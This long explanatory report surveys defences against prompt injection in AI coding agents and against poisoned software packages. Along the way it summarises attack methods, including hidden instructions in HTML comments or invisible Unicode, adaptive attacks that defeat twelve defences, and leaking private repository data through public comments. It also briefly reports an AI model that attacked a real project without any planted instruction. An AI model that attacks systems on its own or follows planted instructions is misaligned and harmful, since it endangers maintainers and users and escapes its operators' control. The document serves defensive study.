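*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to a computer that runs every program with full administrative powers. It proposes ranking the sources of instructions by role, so that the model follows the higher-ranked source when two conflict. Vendors now train this ranking into their models, and OpenAI has since added a developer role between the system and user roles.

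*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) describes the rule as a process of elimination. The model starts with every possible response and goes through the sources from highest rank to lowest, removing responses that break each source's instructions. It ignores any instruction that would leave no response. Taken literally, this rule allows a stranger's request that conflicts with no higher-ranked instruction, so a developer still has to state what the agent must not do.

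In an encouraging early test in 2024, SecAlign found that a simple attack succeeded 1% of the time against GPT-4o mini, which reportedly used the instruction hierarchy.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini further. An attacking model wrote messages that conflicted with higher-ranked instructions and revised them after each failure, while a small program graded GPT-5-Mini's responses. Some of the exercises only looked like conflicts, so GPT-5-Mini couldn't do well by refusing everything. After training, the share of attacks it resisted in OpenAI's static prompt-injection test rose from 44% to 100%. On another benchmark, its score rose only from 88% to 91%.

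OpenAI also paid 127 people to attack the model and revise their attempts, with bonuses for success:

| System | Tasks in which an attack succeeded | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 33 | 1.5% |
| After training | 11.7% | 52 | 0.4% |
| After training, with a monitor checking its answers | 7.1% | 43 | 0.2% |

These tasks involved rules such as keeping a PIN secret, so the rates don't apply directly to an agent that reads a repository. An automated attacker also kept improving against the trained model, though more slowly when the monitor was on.

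A ranking can also backfire if the harness gives text the wrong rank. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that training gives text with a privileged label more influence over the model, whoever wrote it. This fits the success of malicious instruction files in the GitInject tests.

The ranks are also too coarse to separate a maintainer's comment from a stranger's, because both reach the agent as tool results. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that no earlier published method trained models on more than three or four levels.

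### Classifiers and their false alarms

A classifier is a separate, usually small model that scores text for signs of an attack. The harness blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. A classifier can check a fetched issue, a proposed tool call or the agent's final answer. Developers can add one without retraining the main model.

MELON, one of the twelve defences, checks tool calls by running the agent twice. The second run replaces the user's request with a request to summarise the text the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call again, that text probably caused it. Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 95% when the attacker did. They also got past three ordinary classifiers more than 90% of the time and a fourth 71% of the time.

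Simpler detectors miss more attacks. Ying and colleagues tested three on 315 malicious files and 315 harmless ones. None of the three flagged a harmless file, but a search for known attack phrases caught no attacks, a length limit caught 11.1% of them, and a check for repetitive text caught 17.8%.

Making a detector more sensitive usually causes more false alarms. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) argues that developers should judge classifiers at low false-alarm rates, because blocking legitimate text interrupts work and makes people trust the safeguard less. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) cites work by Kholkar and Ahuja that found high rates of both missed attacks and false alarms.

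False alarms are especially a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless text. Nakibly and Babo found 43 attacks in 142.7 million GitHub items. On those items, the classifier would catch about 41 attacks and raise about 1.4 million false alarms. Even in Gemini CLI's repository, where roughly one issue or pull request in 2,000 was an attack, it would raise about 20 false alarms for each attack.

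### Removing hidden text

A simple program rule can delete HTML comments or invisible characters regardless of what they say, so rewording the hidden instruction doesn't help the attacker. Deleting comments stopped every otherwise successful attack in Nakibly and Babo's 2026 replay, but they had found those attacks by searching for hidden comments, so the replay couldn't show how well the filter works against other methods. Ying and colleagues' toolkit can also hide instructions in invisible Unicode, email headers and PDF metadata. Each of these needs its own rule, and none of these rules stops an instruction written in visible text.

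### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mostly used programs that try an attack, score the result and revise the text. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Over 95% |
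| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the data | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt against jailbreaks | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Separates instructions and data | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the right answer | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Classifies text | Over 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifies text | Over 90% |
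| PIGuard | Classifies text | 71% |
| Model Armor | Classifies text | Over 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Compares tool calls from two runs | 76–95% |

The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers used different benchmarks and models. They also don't give the chance that a single attempt succeeds, because the attackers could try many times. The attackers also had plenty of computing power and, in the classifier tests, could see the classifier's score. In the part of the competition that compared people with a program, the program succeeded in 69% of scenarios, while the participants together succeeded in all of them.

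An outsider attacking a real triage agent would usually get less feedback. But anyone can copy a public workflow and practise on the copy, as Khan did with Cline's.

### Newer models and stronger attackers

Recent models resist prompt injection much better than the ones in that study. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested them without outside defences. Sixteen AI agents shared notes as they looked for text that would make a target model call an unrelated tool. The agents could make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios.

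Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacking agents that also ran on Argon in 87% of scenarios after 150 attempts and 66% after all 320. Against agents running on the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash, it resisted in at least 99% of scenarios after 150 attempts, so its apparent security depended on how capable the attacker was. Against the Argon attackers, three open-weight models resisted in only 1% of scenarios.

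Kurakin and colleagues chose mostly harmless tool calls to request, so that they could separate a model's resistance to planted instructions from its knowledge of what is dangerous. A model might be more likely to refuse to leak a key.

### SkillShield and pikit on coding agents

*SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that adds a security policy to a coding agent's system prompt. A language model writes the policy, up to 10,000 characters long, from examples of known attacks. Across six models, a general policy reduced the success rate of harmful actions from 67.4% to 43.6%. The classifier Llama Guard 3 did about as well, at 42.7%. A policy for one type of attack reduced the rate to 14.5%, but the developer has to know the type in advance.

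With the policy in place, agents refused an average of only 0.14% of 731 ordinary programming tasks on safety grounds, although Wu and colleagues didn't check whether the agents completed the rest. They also didn't test the policy against attackers who adapted to it, or separately measure how well it works against instructions planted in project files.

Ying and colleagues used their toolkit, pikit, to test nine defences that change the prompt of a coding agent called pi. They chose the nine attack combinations that had worked best in earlier tests and ran 35 cases of each. On average, the defences reduced the attacks' success rate from 6.00% to 1.69%.

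That figure is an average for defences tested one at a time, so it doesn't measure the combined effect of all nine. The best two, a warning with examples and a written ranking of instructions, each reduced the number of successful attacks from 19 to one. Ten attacks still succeeded when the user's request was repeated after the data. The attacks were static, and all the tests used one unnamed model.

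### What a relative reduction leaves

A relative reduction is the fall in the success rate divided by the original rate. For pikit, this is (6.00 − 1.69) / 6.00 = 71.8%. The same reduction leaves very different risks depending on the starting point:

| Success rate before | After a 71.8% reduction | Chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.7% | 29% |
| 50% | 14.1% | 95% |
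| 90% | 25.4% | 99.7% |

SkillShield's general policy achieved a relative reduction of 35%, but more than four in ten harmful requests still succeeded.

### Whether an imperfect defence is worth having

Some researchers hold that a defence is not a security boundary if an attacker can eventually get past it. By this standard, a defence should be as dependable as a parameterised database query. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence is not robust if any adaptive attack defeats it. Maloyan and Namiot call for system-wide design changes instead of improvised filters.

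Others value defences that force attackers to work harder. Guo and colleagues found that people made more attempts against the better-protected models and succeeded less often. Nasr and colleagues call classifiers "useful—but limited" because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks. This helps because most injections found on the web are crude.

The evidence supports the first group on guarantees. Low success rates for static attacks were a poor guide to how the twelve defences would perform against a determined attacker, and even Gemini 4 Argon failed in a third of scenarios. These results don't prove that every future filter or training method will fail, or that the current ones are useless.

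There is also evidence that layering defenses can make an attacker work harder. In Guo and colleagues' test, training and a monitor together reduced the success rate per attempt from 1.5% to 0.2%. But an attacker may have to do the extra work only once, since injected text that succeeds against one project often succeeds against others. Better AI models can also help more with finding such text.

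Adding a layer of defense helps only if it stops attacks that the other layers miss. Two classifiers that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same attacks. Nasr and colleagues bypassed combinations of classifiers, and Guo and colleagues found that some added safeguards made their trained model less robust to static attacks.

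## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Training and filters sometimes fail, so a project also needs to limit the harm an agent can do after it follows a planted instruction. Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce those limits, since an attacker who can steer the model may also get it to ignore its own rules. OpenAI advises companies to use permission controls that still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. Such controls don't depend on why the agent misbehaves, so they could also restrain an agent like Claude Mythos 5, which attacked a real project without any planted instruction.

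### Dangerous combinations of abilities

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The attacker places instructions in the untrusted content and receives the data through the outside channel. Some channels are easy to overlook, such as the web address of an image the agent loads or a link it shows the user. Vendors have usually fixed reported cases by closing the channel, but a user who connects tools from different sources can recreate all three conditions.

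Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. It allows an agent at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

If an agent needs all three, a person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to provide another reliable check.

The lethal trifecta covers only theft, whereas the Rule of Two also covers damage, because B includes sensitive systems and C includes making changes. The difference matters for a review agent that reads strangers' pull requests on a public repository:

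| Review agent | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Can read its model key and post comments | All three conditions | All three properties |
| Can't read any secrets, but can post comments | No private data to steal | A and C only |
| Can't read any secrets, but can merge code | No private data to steal | All three, because the main branch is a sensitive system |

The second agent passes both tests, but a stranger could still trick it into approving malicious code. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent "lower consequence" results such as misinformation in an agent's answer. But a wrong answer from a review agent can be serious if it leads a maintainer to merge code.

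Both tests also require a complete list of what the agent can reach, including indirect routes such as the cache that Cline's triage agent shared with the release job.

An agent can change properties during a session if the order is safe. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the web without access to private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. The loss has to be permanent because text from the web is still in the agent's context.

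### Six restrictive designs

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from one principle. After an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects. They describe six designs that apply the principle to different degrees:

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
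|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Get the wrong action chosen, if the attacker wrote the request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change the content that goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A model without tools reads each document separately and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about the attacker's own document |
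| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and uses tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted data | Falsify what the quarantined model extracts |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and sends untrusted text to models without tools | Change the content that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt after turning it into a specific request, such as a database query | Influence that request |

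The example triage agent could use map-reduce to find duplicate issues. A model without tools would compare the new issue with one old issue at a time and answer yes or no. An instruction hidden in an old issue could produce one false match, but it couldn't affect the other comparisons.

Coding agents are harder to restrict. In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues considered for them, a quarantined model converts outside documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, with names limited to a length such as 30 characters. An injection is unlikely to survive the conversion, but the coding agent loses the explanations and examples that a programmer would normally read.

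Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents for specific jobs and combining several of the designs.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, a code-then-execute system from Google DeepMind, fixes a weakness in the dual LLM design, which Willison proposed in 2023. In that design, the privileged model never receives untrusted text and handles the quarantined model's results only by reference. But an attacker can still influence those results. If a result contains an email address, for example, the attacker may be able to substitute their own, and the privileged model may then send them a private document.

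Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how CaMeL tracks where each value came from. Suppose the maintainer of the log-summarising library asks an agent to email a private crash log to the person fixing issue 12. CaMeL would handle the request in five steps:

1. The privileged model reads only the maintainer's request. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that fetches the issue, finds the address, opens the log and sends it.
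2. An interpreter, the software that runs this program, fetches the issue and records that strangers can write in it.
3. The interpreter passes the issue to the quarantined model, which may return only an email address. A stranger has posted a comment claiming to be the person fixing the bug, so the model returns the stranger's address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the issue. It then opens the log and records that the log is private.
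5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a policy that allows private files to go only to addresses the maintainer trusts. The stranger's address isn't one of them, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the maintainer.

The comment couldn't have added a new step, such as deleting a file, because the privileged model wrote the program before any model read the comment. The dual LLM design would also have blocked a new step, but it would have sent the log to the stranger.

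CaMeL's developers use the term "capabilities" for the records attached to each value. Unlike Hardy's capabilities, these records don't grant permission by themselves. *SPA* (2026), which describes a later system of this kind, notes that CaMeL's capabilities support two kinds of policy. One limits who may receive a piece of data, and the other requires a tool input, such as a recipient's address, to come from a trusted source.

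### CaMeL's results and the gaps in its guarantee

According to Maloyan and Namiot, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's simulated office tasks with provable security, but this figure depends heavily on the model and settings. When Hu, Jacob and colleagues ran CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Twin Agent* (2026), it completed only 30.9% of tasks, compared with 61.9% for an undefended agent. No attacks succeeded against CaMeL, while 41.5% succeeded against the undefended agent. Hu and colleagues allowed the privileged model three attempts instead of the usual ten, which they say lowered CaMeL's completion rate from about 35%.

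Much of the drop in completed tasks can come from the policy checks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report that turning the checks on halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completed. But AgentDojo may not be a hard test of the checks. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) found that CaMeL resisted all 105 attacks in the workplace-chat tasks even with the checks off, so separating the two models was enough to stop them.

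CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the quarantined model's output is true. If the maintainer asks for a summary of an issue, an attacker can make the summary false without breaking any policy. The guarantee also doesn't help if the maintainer pastes an attacker's text into the request, because the privileged model then reads it. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and if a policy often requires approval, users may start approving actions without looking.

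Garby and colleagues found gaps in the tracking too. A program can reveal a secret by skipping a step. For example, if a program changes a value only when an account balance is low, an unchanged value shows that the balance is high. CaMeL doesn't mark that value as secret, because the step that would have changed it never ran. CaMeL can also leak a little information each time a policy blocks a program and the system tries again.

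Garby and colleagues built a replacement with machine-checked proofs that it tracks data and applies policies correctly, though the proofs can't show that the policies themselves are right. With its checks on, the replacement completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

Other successors try to make separation less restrictive. ELBA, the system in *Language-Based Agent Control*, lets the model that reads untrusted data use some tools but limits what it may do with them. With policies on, it completed roughly twice as many workplace-chat tasks as CaMeL. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes two extensions to longer or shared work. GAAP keeps a record of what an agent has disclosed in earlier tasks, and multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents through separate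 channels.

### Rules for each tool call

A developer can also check each tool call before it runs, without changing the agent's design. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that does this with rules about tools and their inputs. The program blocks any call that no rule allows, an approach known as default-deny.

A rule could limit the triage agent to labelling the issue that started the job, using only labels from the approved list. A hijacked agent could still choose the wrong label, but it couldn't relabel other issues or install a package.

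Fixed rules can be too strict for an agent that learns what it needs as it works. Progent therefore has a language model write the first policy from the user's request and propose changes later. Since an attacker could influence those proposals, an ordinary logic program compares each new policy with the old one. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, Progent applies a new policy *P′* automatically only when:

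*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

The new policy can't allow anything that the old one blocked unless the change is approved. Only 6% of the updates in AgentDojo expanded what the policy allowed.

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. In these tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies instead, no attacks succeeded.

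Progent's protection depends on the quality of its policies. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that a malicious tool result could lead to an update that loosens them. Progent also checks only tool calls, so it wouldn't stop a hijacked agent from posting a misleading review through a permitted comment tool.

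Rules are hardest to write for an agent that can run any command, because a harmless-looking command may do more than its name suggests. For example, the file-search command `find` can also run other programs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest replacing it with a tool that can only search.

### Sandboxes, network limits and separate jobs

GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents in CI/CD, combines several ordinary security controls. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) says the system's designers assumed an agent would try to misuse anything it could reach.

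The agent runs in a container, an isolated environment on the runner, and has no access to secrets. A separate program holds the model API key and adds it to the agent's requests, so a hijacked agent can use the model but can't read the key. A firewall lets the agent contact only approved internet addresses.

The agent can read from GitHub but can only propose changes, such as a comment or a pull request, which the system holds until the agent has finished. Other software then checks that the workflow's author allowed that type of change, limits the number of changes, and removes secrets and unwanted links. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes another job that checks for signs of prompt injection and malicious code before the changes take effect. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, workflows triggered by pull requests don't run on pull requests from forks by default.

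Each control leaves something for an attacker to exploit:

| Control | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Access to files and programs outside the permitted area | Damage to files the agent is allowed to edit |
| Network allow-list | Sending data to an unapproved server | Leaks through an approved site, and poisoned packages from an approved registry |
| Short-lived credentials with few permissions | Long-term or wide use of a stolen token | Misuse of those permissions before the token expires |
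| Default-deny tool rules | Unexpected actions, such as publishing a release | Harmful use of an allowed action |
| Separate read and write jobs | Unchecked changes and floods of comments | False or malicious content that passes the checks |

None of these controls makes a review accurate, and manipulated reviews still succeeded against restricted tools in the GitInject tests.

The controls also fail if a project gives the agent too much access. In July 2026, the security company Noma Security published GitLost, a proof-of-concept attack on a workflow built with GitHub's system. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* reports that the agent could read private repositories and post public comments, and that an instruction in a public issue was enough to make it post private content publicly, another example of the lethal trifecta. A firewall doesn't help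 when the leak goes through an approved public comment, and a filter that looks for keys may miss ordinary private text. Limiting the agent's token to the public repository would have prevented it from reading the private data.

Security specialists at Amazon's cloud division and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, consider default-deny tool rules the most important of these controls because they work even when the model misbehaves. Their guidance, as reported in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, also calls for automatic shutdown when an agent crosses a set limit. The system would revoke the agent's credentials, cut off its network access and disable its tools. It would also keep a tamper-proof record of every prompt and tool call.

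### Why human approval often fails

The Rule of Two relies on a person to approve each risky action when an agent needs all three properties, but people stop reading requests when they see too many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are probably safe.

A test with dangerous commands gives stronger evidence. According to Hyrax, people testing Claude Code for Anthropic blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate stayed steady.

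Anthropic benefits from this result because it sells an agent that is more convenient without constant approval requests. Users of the automatic mode on its business plans submit about 25% more pull requests. The classifier also let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and it could do worse against an attacker who designs commands to get past it. Still, people blocked only one dangerous command in seven, so human approval is a poor last line of defence.

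Sandboxing avoids many of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new ability.

Even a careful person can approve the wrong thing if the request is misleading. In the attacks described earlier, an approval box named a harmless file when the edit would change a different one, and an agent reported that it had checked code it had never fetched. The harness should therefore show what will happen, such as the real file and the full code change, instead of relying on the model's summary.

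A hijacked agent can also avoid the approval step. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that the agent could add a malicious package to the project's code instead of installing it. The developer might then install the package by hand when the program fails to run.

People might review approval requests more carefully if there were fewer of them. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting work, and suggests that they read plans more carefully than individual commands. They may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to security, such as disliking the approach. A project could require human approval only for rare actions with serious effects, such as merging code or publishing a release, and let ordinary software decide the rest.

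### What strict separation costs a coding agent

The main objection to strict separation is that it makes agents much less useful. This is especially true of coding agents, which have to read a bug report, try a fix, read the error and change their plan. A plan written before the agent has read anything may be wrong by the second step.

Hu and colleagues measured this cost on 232 bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real GitHub issues. They added an instruction to each issue telling the agent to create or delete a file. The table also includes their AgentDojo results:

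| Test and model | Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | Strict separation | 0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

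The 0% completion rate exaggerates the problem. The strictly separated agent received no information from the bug reports, so it had to fix bugs without knowing what they were. A real project would let at least some restricted information through.

Twin Agent splits the work between an agent that reads the issue but can't run commands and another that can run commands but never sees the issue. At each step, the first can send the second a hint of up to 100 characters, which a detector checks for signs of an attack. The hints are kept short because successful injections against the strongest models tend to be long. Longer hints helped the system fix more bugs but also made attacks more likely to succeed.

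Hu and colleagues then attacked Twin Agent with malicious hints written specifically for it. They could always get the first agent to forward the hints, and the second agent carried out the attack in 11 of the 232 tasks (4.7%). When they reran those 11 tasks five times each, none of the attacks worked, so success seems to depend partly on chance. Twin Agent offers no formal guarantee and costs about twice as much per task as an ordinary agent.

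Twin Agent completed more AgentDojo tasks overall than the undefended agent, but only 66.7% of the workplace-chat tasks, compared with 90.5% for the undefended agent. In the bug-fixing test, the agent that runs commands could also read the repository freely, so the test doesn't show how well the design would resist instructions planted in a project's own files.

Systems that track data have a different problem, known as label creep. Once an agent reads something marked as sensitive or untrusted, everything it produces afterwards may need the same mark. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measure the loss as:

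loss = marked tool calls / all tool calls

If a single agent makes 20 tool calls and reads marked data on the third, the last 18 calls (90%) carry the mark. A strict policy might block many of them even if they are harmless.

Gregory and colleagues simulated thousands of tasks to test whether dividing work among several agents would help. Marks spread less when agents could communicate directly, because fewer agents had to pass along marked data. In one test with five working agents, sending all messages through a central agent raised the loss about 5 percentage points above that of the best arrangement. Limiting sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. So did using more agents, though adding them could greatly increase the number of connections to monitor. No arrangement eliminated the loss, so they conclude that such systems also need a safe way to remove marks. The simulation used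 no language models and treated every marked call as a possible loss, so it doesn't predict how many real tasks would fail.

Strict separation interferes much less with a narrow job. The example triage agent works almost as well if it can only choose a label from a list. The coding agent on the maintainer's laptop has to read issues and run commands, so the maintainer might accept looser separation and keep the publishing credentials somewhere else. A hijacked agent then couldn't publish a release directly, but it could still write malicious code that the maintainer later approves.

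## Defences against poisoned packages

Defences against poisoned packages start with the maintainer who publishes a release and continue at the registry and on the machine that installs the release. Restrictions on an agent's tool calls don't protect a project from a poisoned package, because the package's code runs outside the agent's harness.

### Logins and publishing tokens

Since the start of 2024, PyPI has required everyone who publishes to use two-factor authentication (2FA), which adds a second proof of identity to the password. One-time codes are a weak second factor because an attacker can trick a maintainer into typing one into a fake site. This happened in July 2025 to num2words, a library that converts numbers to words. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook reports that the fake site passed each code to PyPI within a fraction of a second. The attackers then created upload tokens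 and published two malicious releases.

PyPI recommends a hardware key, which checks the site's address and doesn't respond to a fake one. A hardware key would have stopped the num2words attack but not the March attack on LiteLLM, because the LiteLLM attackers stole a token and never had to log in.

npm is making stolen tokens less useful. In November 2025 it retired its oldest type of token and made 2FA the default for new tokens with write access, according to GitHub's *npm security update* (2025). Maintainers could still create tokens that bypass 2FA. As GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) explains, these tokens can no longer create other tokens, add maintainers or change who may publish a package. GitHub plans to stop them from publishing directly in January 2027. They will then only be able to stage a release, which stays private until a maintainer approves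 it with 2FA. This rule would probably have stopped the unauthorised Cline release and the spread of CanisterWorm, since both relied on stolen npm tokens.

### Trusted publishing

Trusted publishing removes the stored token. The maintainer tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish the package, and the registry accepts an upload only if the CI service's short-lived token matches both. PyPI introduced the method in April 2023 and npm adopted it in July 2025, according to Petri's *GitHub Announces New Security Updates to Block NPM Supply Chain Attacks*.

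In May 2026 somebody published three malicious versions of durabletask, a Microsoft library for long-running tasks, to PyPI within 35 minutes. SafeDep's *Malicious durabletask on PyPI* attributes them to a stolen PyPI token and reports no sign of tampering in the library's repository. If no token had been stored, the attacker could not have published them that way. But VentureBeat reports that the attack began with a compromised GitHub account, and the attacker might have used that account to start a trusted workflow instead.

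A project also has to delete its old tokens, which Ultralytics failed to do.

Trusted publishing works only with a few large CI services, so maintainers who publish from elsewhere still need tokens. Stephane Robert argues on his blog that trusted publishing concentrates risk, because the security of many packages depends on those few services.

### What an attestation proves

A workflow that uses trusted publishing can also generate an attestation, a signed statement that links a package file to the repository, commit and workflow that produced it. Sigstore, a free signing service, issues the workflow a short-lived certificate and records the signature in a public log. SLSA specifies what such statements should contain and how well a project should protect its builds.

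Attestations help users notice a release that didn't come from the usual workflow. In March, attackers uploaded malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, so those versions could not have carried a genuine attestation from LiteLLM's pipeline. The missing attestation would have been a warning if LiteLLM had already been publishing attestations and users had been checking for them.

An attestation doesn't show that anyone authorised the code. In July 2026 an attacker poisoned five versions of packages from AsyncAPI, a project that makes tools for describing how programs exchange messages. Microsoft (2026) traced the attack through these steps:

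1. The attacker opened a pull request, and a workflow triggered by the risky `pull_request_target` event ran its code.
2. The attacker apparently took the access token of the project's bot, although the public log doesn't show the theft.
3. Using the bot's identity, the attacker added malicious code to branches that publish automatically.
4. AsyncAPI's normal release workflows built, signed and published the packages.

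The attestations named the right repositories, commits and workflows, but nobody at AsyncAPI had approved the commits. In June 2026, Microsoft found the same problem in 32 packages from the software company Red Hat. Attackers had published them through Red Hat's own workflow.

### Protecting the release job

If attestations can't protect a compromised workflow, the project has to protect the workflow itself. PyPI advises maintainers to avoid risky triggers, keep text from strangers out of commands, and pin the tools a workflow uses. It recommends Zizmor, a program that searches workflows for these mistakes.

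Finding a weakness isn't enough to prevent an attack. Someone demonstrated AsyncAPI's weakness in April, and a proposed fix had been waiting for review for about eight weeks when the attack happened.

A project can also make the release job wait for a person's approval. This could have stopped the AsyncAPI packages if the reviewer had noticed the malicious code. It did not stop the October attack on LiteLLM, because the attacker had two engineers' tokens. Requiring the approver to pass a new 2FA check, as npm's staged publishing does, would make such an attack harder.

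### Quarantine and the 14-day rule

Once a malicious release reaches the registry, defenders try to remove it before many people install it. PyPI can now quarantine a project automatically when enough trusted reporters flag it. It quarantined Telnyx this way in March 2026, but the malicious versions had already been available for 3 hours 42 minutes. Nobody had reported them for the first 1 hour 45 minutes.

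PyPI also closed a security gap that, as far as it knows, attackers had not used. A release can contain several files, such as wheels for different operating systems, and maintainers could add files years after publication. An attacker with a stolen token could therefore have added a malicious file to an old, trusted version. Since July 2026, PyPI has rejected new files for releases more than 14 days old (PyPI, *Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026).

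Blocking new files on releases more than 14 days old appears to affect few projects. Among the 15,000 most popular packages, only 56 had added files for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. Across all of PyPI, 1,295 projects had added files that late in roughly a year, according to *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, a discussion among Python developers. These projects can publish a new version instead.

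The rule would not have stopped any of the PyPI attacks described so far, because those attackers published new releases. PyPI also warns users not to rely on it yet, since their tools cannot confirm that a release is closed.

### Install hooks in npm 12

npm 12 skips any install hook that the user hasn't approved, prints a warning and finishes the installation. The project keeps its approvals in a file that the whole team can share.

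By default, npm 12 also blocks two less obvious ways for a package to run code during installation. The first is a small file that makes npm compile code even though the package declares no hook. Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, reports that variants of the Miasma worm used such files to get past scanners that looked only for hooks. The second is a dependency fetched directly from a Git repository. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), the dependency's settings could replace the Git program that npm runs, which let it execute code even when the user had turned hooks off.

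These defaults would have stopped the Red Hat malware, which started from an install hook, but not the AsyncAPI malware, which ran when a program loaded the package. The AsyncAPI attack came a week after npm 12's release, so attackers already had a way around the new protection.

Some legitimate packages need their hooks, for example to compile a component. If npm skips that step, the installation appears to succeed but the program fails later. Before approving a hook, a developer can see the command it runs but not what that command will do. A coding agent with unrestricted command-line access could also approve hooks itself, so a planted instruction might cause it to undo the protection.

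### Lock files and pinning

A lock file records the exact version of every dependency, including transitive ones. A secure lock file also records a hash of each package file (a short value calculated from the file's contents), so the installer can reject an altered file. PyPI notes that the common command `pip freeze` records only names and versions, so its output isn't a secure lock file.

Anyone who had locked LiteLLM to an earlier version was safe in March, because the installer did not fetch the new one. A lock file with hashes would also have protected users from a malicious file added to an old release.

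Pinning doesn't help if the pinned release is already malicious. A developer who updated a lock file while LiteLLM 1.82.8 was available would have recorded the malware's hash, and every later installation from that file would have passed the hash check. A library's lock file also doesn't protect its users, because their installers don't use it when selecting versions of the library's dependencies.

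The tools in a workflow need pinning too. VentureBeat describes a compromised GitHub component that stole credentials from every workflow using it, except those that pinned it to the full identifier of a safe commit. The same precaution would have protected projects from the altered Trivy tags in March.

### How much a cooldown helps

A cooldown keeps an installer from using a release until the release has been out for a set time, which gives other people time to find malware in it. The Python installers pip and uv both support cooldowns. npm added one in February 2026 but leaves it off by default, while pnpm, another JavaScript package manager, waits 24 hours by default. GitHub's Dependabot waits three days before proposing an ordinary dependency update, according to SecurityWeek.

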